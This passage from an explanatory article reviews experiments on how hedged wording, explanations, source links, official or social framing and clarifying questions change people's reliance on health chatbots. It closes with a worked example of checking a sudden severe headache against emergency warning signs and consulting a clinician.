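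Both kinds of hedging phrase lowered overreliance by more than they raised underreliance. This is surprising because the researchers placed the phrases at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones. If the phrases had only made people more suspicious, people should have rejected right and wrong answers equally. The likely explanation is that some people checked other sources. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported doing their own search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. People without AI searched for 92.9% of the questions and got 74.2% right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw unhedged AI answers.

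Overall accuracy rose to 72.8% in the group that saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure"). It was 67.9% in the group that saw impersonal hedges, which was not significantly better than with no hedging. The first-person wording also made people less willing to use the system in future, which gives companies a reason to avoid it.

Hedging at random would work badly for an accurate chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and hedges all of them with "I'm not sure". If people reacted as they did in this experiment, they would reject about 27 more right answers and only about 8 more wrong ones. If the chatbot hedged half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, they would reject about 3 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. The hedge therefore needs to appear more often on answers that are more likely to be wrong. The analysis behind these figures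 was exploratory, so the exact balance is uncertain.

Small changes in wording can also greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the published figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is too large to dismiss.

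### Explanations, links and contradictions

Readers tend to take fluent text as a sign of accuracy, so an explanation may not help them judge an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of explanations and links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In August 2024, they gave 308 US adults difficult general-knowledge questions, with prepared answers from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time.

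| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more of both. Links raised the share of right answers people accepted by 6 percentage points and lowered the share of wrong answers they accepted by 10.

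People would still be correct more often with links and an explanation than with links alone if more than about 57% of the chatbot's answers are right, which should be true of any chatbot worth using. If a share *p* of its answers are right, people given only links would be correct in 0.734*p* + 0.318(1 − *p*) of cases, and people also given an explanation would be correct in 0.799*p* + 0.231(1 − *p*). For a chatbot that already explains its answers, adding links lowered the share of wrong answers accepted from 82.8% to 76.9%, a useful but modest gain.

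Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may also click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even after clicking, most people gave the chatbot's wrong answer.

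These links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. In Li and Aral's experiment, invented references raised trust as much as valid ones, so a link protects readers only if they open it and find something useful. In a smaller study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and opened sources far more often, perhaps because a researcher was listening.

People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 wrong explanations did. They accepted 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. One of the three stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. Most readers would find a contradiction about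 drug doses harder to notice than one about population, so highlighting might be more useful in medicine. But it would not help readers notice that a consistent answer leaves out a dangerous cause.

### Who the chatbot sounds like

The largest change in reliance came from changing the chatbot's identity. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, studied 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, in August 2024. These women advise families on matters such as vaccination and childbirth, often with little supervision. They saw mock WhatsApp conversations and decided whether to follow the advice.

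One version of the advice gave plain information, another cited what most local health workers do, a third used a story about a colleague, and a fourth was presented as coming from the health department. Half of the advice was wrong. Routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, had a clear official answer. Harder ones involved conflicts, such as a family refusing a hospital birth.

| Version | Routine: right advice followed | Routine: wrong advice followed | Harder: right advice followed | Harder: wrong advice followed |
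|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| What most colleagues do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| A colleague's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

The health department version comes close to ideal on both kinds of question, but the numbers are small. The published percentages imply that the 9.1% was one wrong answer followed out of 11, and the 7.1% was one out of 14. The difference from plain information was still statistically significant for wrong advice, while differences in how often the women rejected right advice were not.

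The women liked the safest version, the health department's, least. When they compared the versions in pairs, the one with colleagues' stories won 53 of its 61 comparisons and the health department's won 11. They found the stories comforting, and some took a colleague's experience as evidence when they weren't sure of the answer. The official tone made them slow down. One woman said she already knew the right answer, but the formal wording made her compare it with the one she was given: "That's how I saw the mistake."

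This explanation is a reason not to expect the same result with patients. Health workers can recognise a false account of the department's rules because they have learned them, but patients usually lack that knowledge and may believe a source that sounds official. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, people found a nurse's advice more credible than an AI's, and an official identity could raise trust in the same way. The warning about friendliness probably applies more widely, since people who don't know the answer are the most likely to accept a comforting story instead.

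### Questions before answers

Even sceptical readers can't correct an answer that is based on incomplete information. In the UK trial by Bean and colleagues, over half of the sampled conversations began with an incomplete description. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built at Google to ask for missing details. In a randomised test, 130 US adults asked both this chatbot and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it was built from, about their own health.

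The new version asked specific questions in 87.7% of its first replies, such as whether the person had recently had an infection or an injury, while the ordinary version asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies. People rated the new version more helpful and better suited to their situation. Their conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the new version and 3.3 with the ordinary one. However, participants had no clear preference when asked which version they would choose for a future topic.

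Smaller studies during its development show how easily the idea can fail. Eight of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before answering, and one said it felt more like talking to a doctor. In the next study, only one of ten answered the chatbot's questions. The replies were long, the questions appeared in different places, and one person thought they were rhetorical. The final design kept the questions in the main column and put the best answer so far beside them.

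Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, so their results don't show whether people got more accurate answers or made better decisions. Asking questions first can also delay help in an emergency. Someone with a drooping face shouldn't have to answer four questions before seeing advice to call an ambulance, so a chatbot designed this way should screen for emergencies first.

### Adjusting to how much people trust it

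The same prompt can help a person who trusts a chatbot too much and discourage someone who trusts it too little. *Adjust for Trust* describes experiments that changed the display based on how much each user currently trusted the AI. Each layperson answered 30 science questions, and each doctor diagnosed 30 written cases. After every problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

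Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. The researchers tried to counter both tendencies by having the AI add an explanation supporting its answer when trust fell below 5. When trust rose above 8, it added reasons the answer might be wrong, such as features of the case that fitted another illness.

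When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Neither change increased the opposite error by as much, and final decisions became 8% to 20% more accurate. Showing the same material all the time worked less well, perhaps because people learn to skim a message they always see. Showing supporting explanations with every diagnosis made doctors less accurate.

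A ten-second pause before people could decide also reduced overreliance when trust was high, at least on the science questions. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low. The supporting explanations may also have helped partly because people had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer.

Health chatbots can't easily use this method because it depends on knowing how much the user trusts the chatbot, which the researchers could not estimate reliably from behaviour alone. Their participants also learned the right answer every time, whereas a patient may never find out. Users can apply one part of the method by asking a chatbot what would make its answer wrong, although this may not work as well as when the chatbot provides that information unprompted.

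### Telling people to see a doctor

One participant in the warning experiment thought every risky example should have told the user to consult a real doctor. This advice has an advantage over a general warning because it gives people something to do. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond.

People don't always follow advice to contact a doctor. The man with double vision stayed at home although ChatGPT had advised him to tell his doctor. But clear advice on what level of care to seek can change decisions, as advice from the symptom app Ada did in the German experiment by Kopka and colleagues. None of the experiments on warnings, wording or tone recorded whether anyone contacted a clinician.

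Advice to see a doctor at the end of every answer has the same weakness as the standing notice. People who have seen it after an answer about dry skin have little reason to take it more seriously after one about chest pain. It would be better to tell people where to get help, how soon and why, for example to go to an emergency department now because their pain began suddenly.

### A worked case: a new severe headache

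Suppose Leila, who is 35 and rarely has headaches, develops a severe one. The experiments support some of the steps she could take, but none tested the whole sequence. The warning signs come from ordinary medical practice.

Before she types anything, she should check for signs of an emergency. A headache that reaches full strength within seconds or a few minutes can mean bleeding around the brain, and she should call an ambulance or get someone to take her to an emergency department. The same applies if she has any of the following:

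- weakness, numbness, a drooping face or trouble speaking
- confusion, unusual drowsiness, fainting or a seizure
- loss of vision or double vision
- a fever with a stiff neck or a rash
- a recent blow to the head

A severe headache during pregnancy or in the weeks after giving birth needs urgent assessment. If other people in the building have headaches too, everyone should go outside and call for help, because the cause could be carbon monoxide.

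If one of these signs appears later, people should stop consulting the chatbot, even if its last reply was reassuring. Whether a reply is reassuring can depend on luck, as the two opposite answers about a brain haemorrhage in the UK trial showed.

Leila has none of these signs, so she can use a chatbot while she arranges to speak to a clinician the same day. She should describe when the pain began, how long it took to reach its worst, where it is and how it differs from earlier headaches. She should also mention recent illness, medical conditions, every medicine she takes and any symptoms she has looked for and doesn't have. She might leave out her contraceptive pill because it seems unrelated, but pills containing oestrogen slightly raise the risk of a clot in the veins that drain the brain.

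Her wording also matters, because asking "Is this a migraine?" steers the chatbot toward migraine. She will learn more by asking what could cause the headache, including anything dangerous, and what other information the chatbot needs before it answers. If she fears a stroke or a clot, she should say so, unlike the man with double vision, who didn't mention his fear.

If the chatbot's answer is migraine, Leila should search for the signs that a severe headache needs emergency care, because looking up migraine symptoms wouldn't reveal a cause the chatbot had missed. She should open a page from a health service or hospital and compare the whole list with her own symptoms. An AI summary above the links doesn't count as a separate check. A few minutes is enough, and if she is still unsure whether she has one of the signs, she should call an emergency or medical advice line instead of searching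 further.

She should write down for the clinician when the headache began, how quickly it built up, any other symptoms, and the name, dose and time of each painkiller. She should mention the pill here too. She should describe all this before mentioning the chatbot's suggestion, which could otherwise influence the clinician's first opinion. The clinician can then measure her blood pressure, look at the back of her eyes, test her strength and balance, and order a scan.

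If the clinician also thinks it is a migraine, Leila can ask what makes a clot or a bleed unlikely. The clinician may cite a normal examination, or it may turn out that nobody had considered the pill. She should also ask which changes would mean coming back and which would mean calling an ambulance. Even if a painkiller has eased the headache by then, she should still talk to the clinician, because dangerous headaches can also improve with painkillers.
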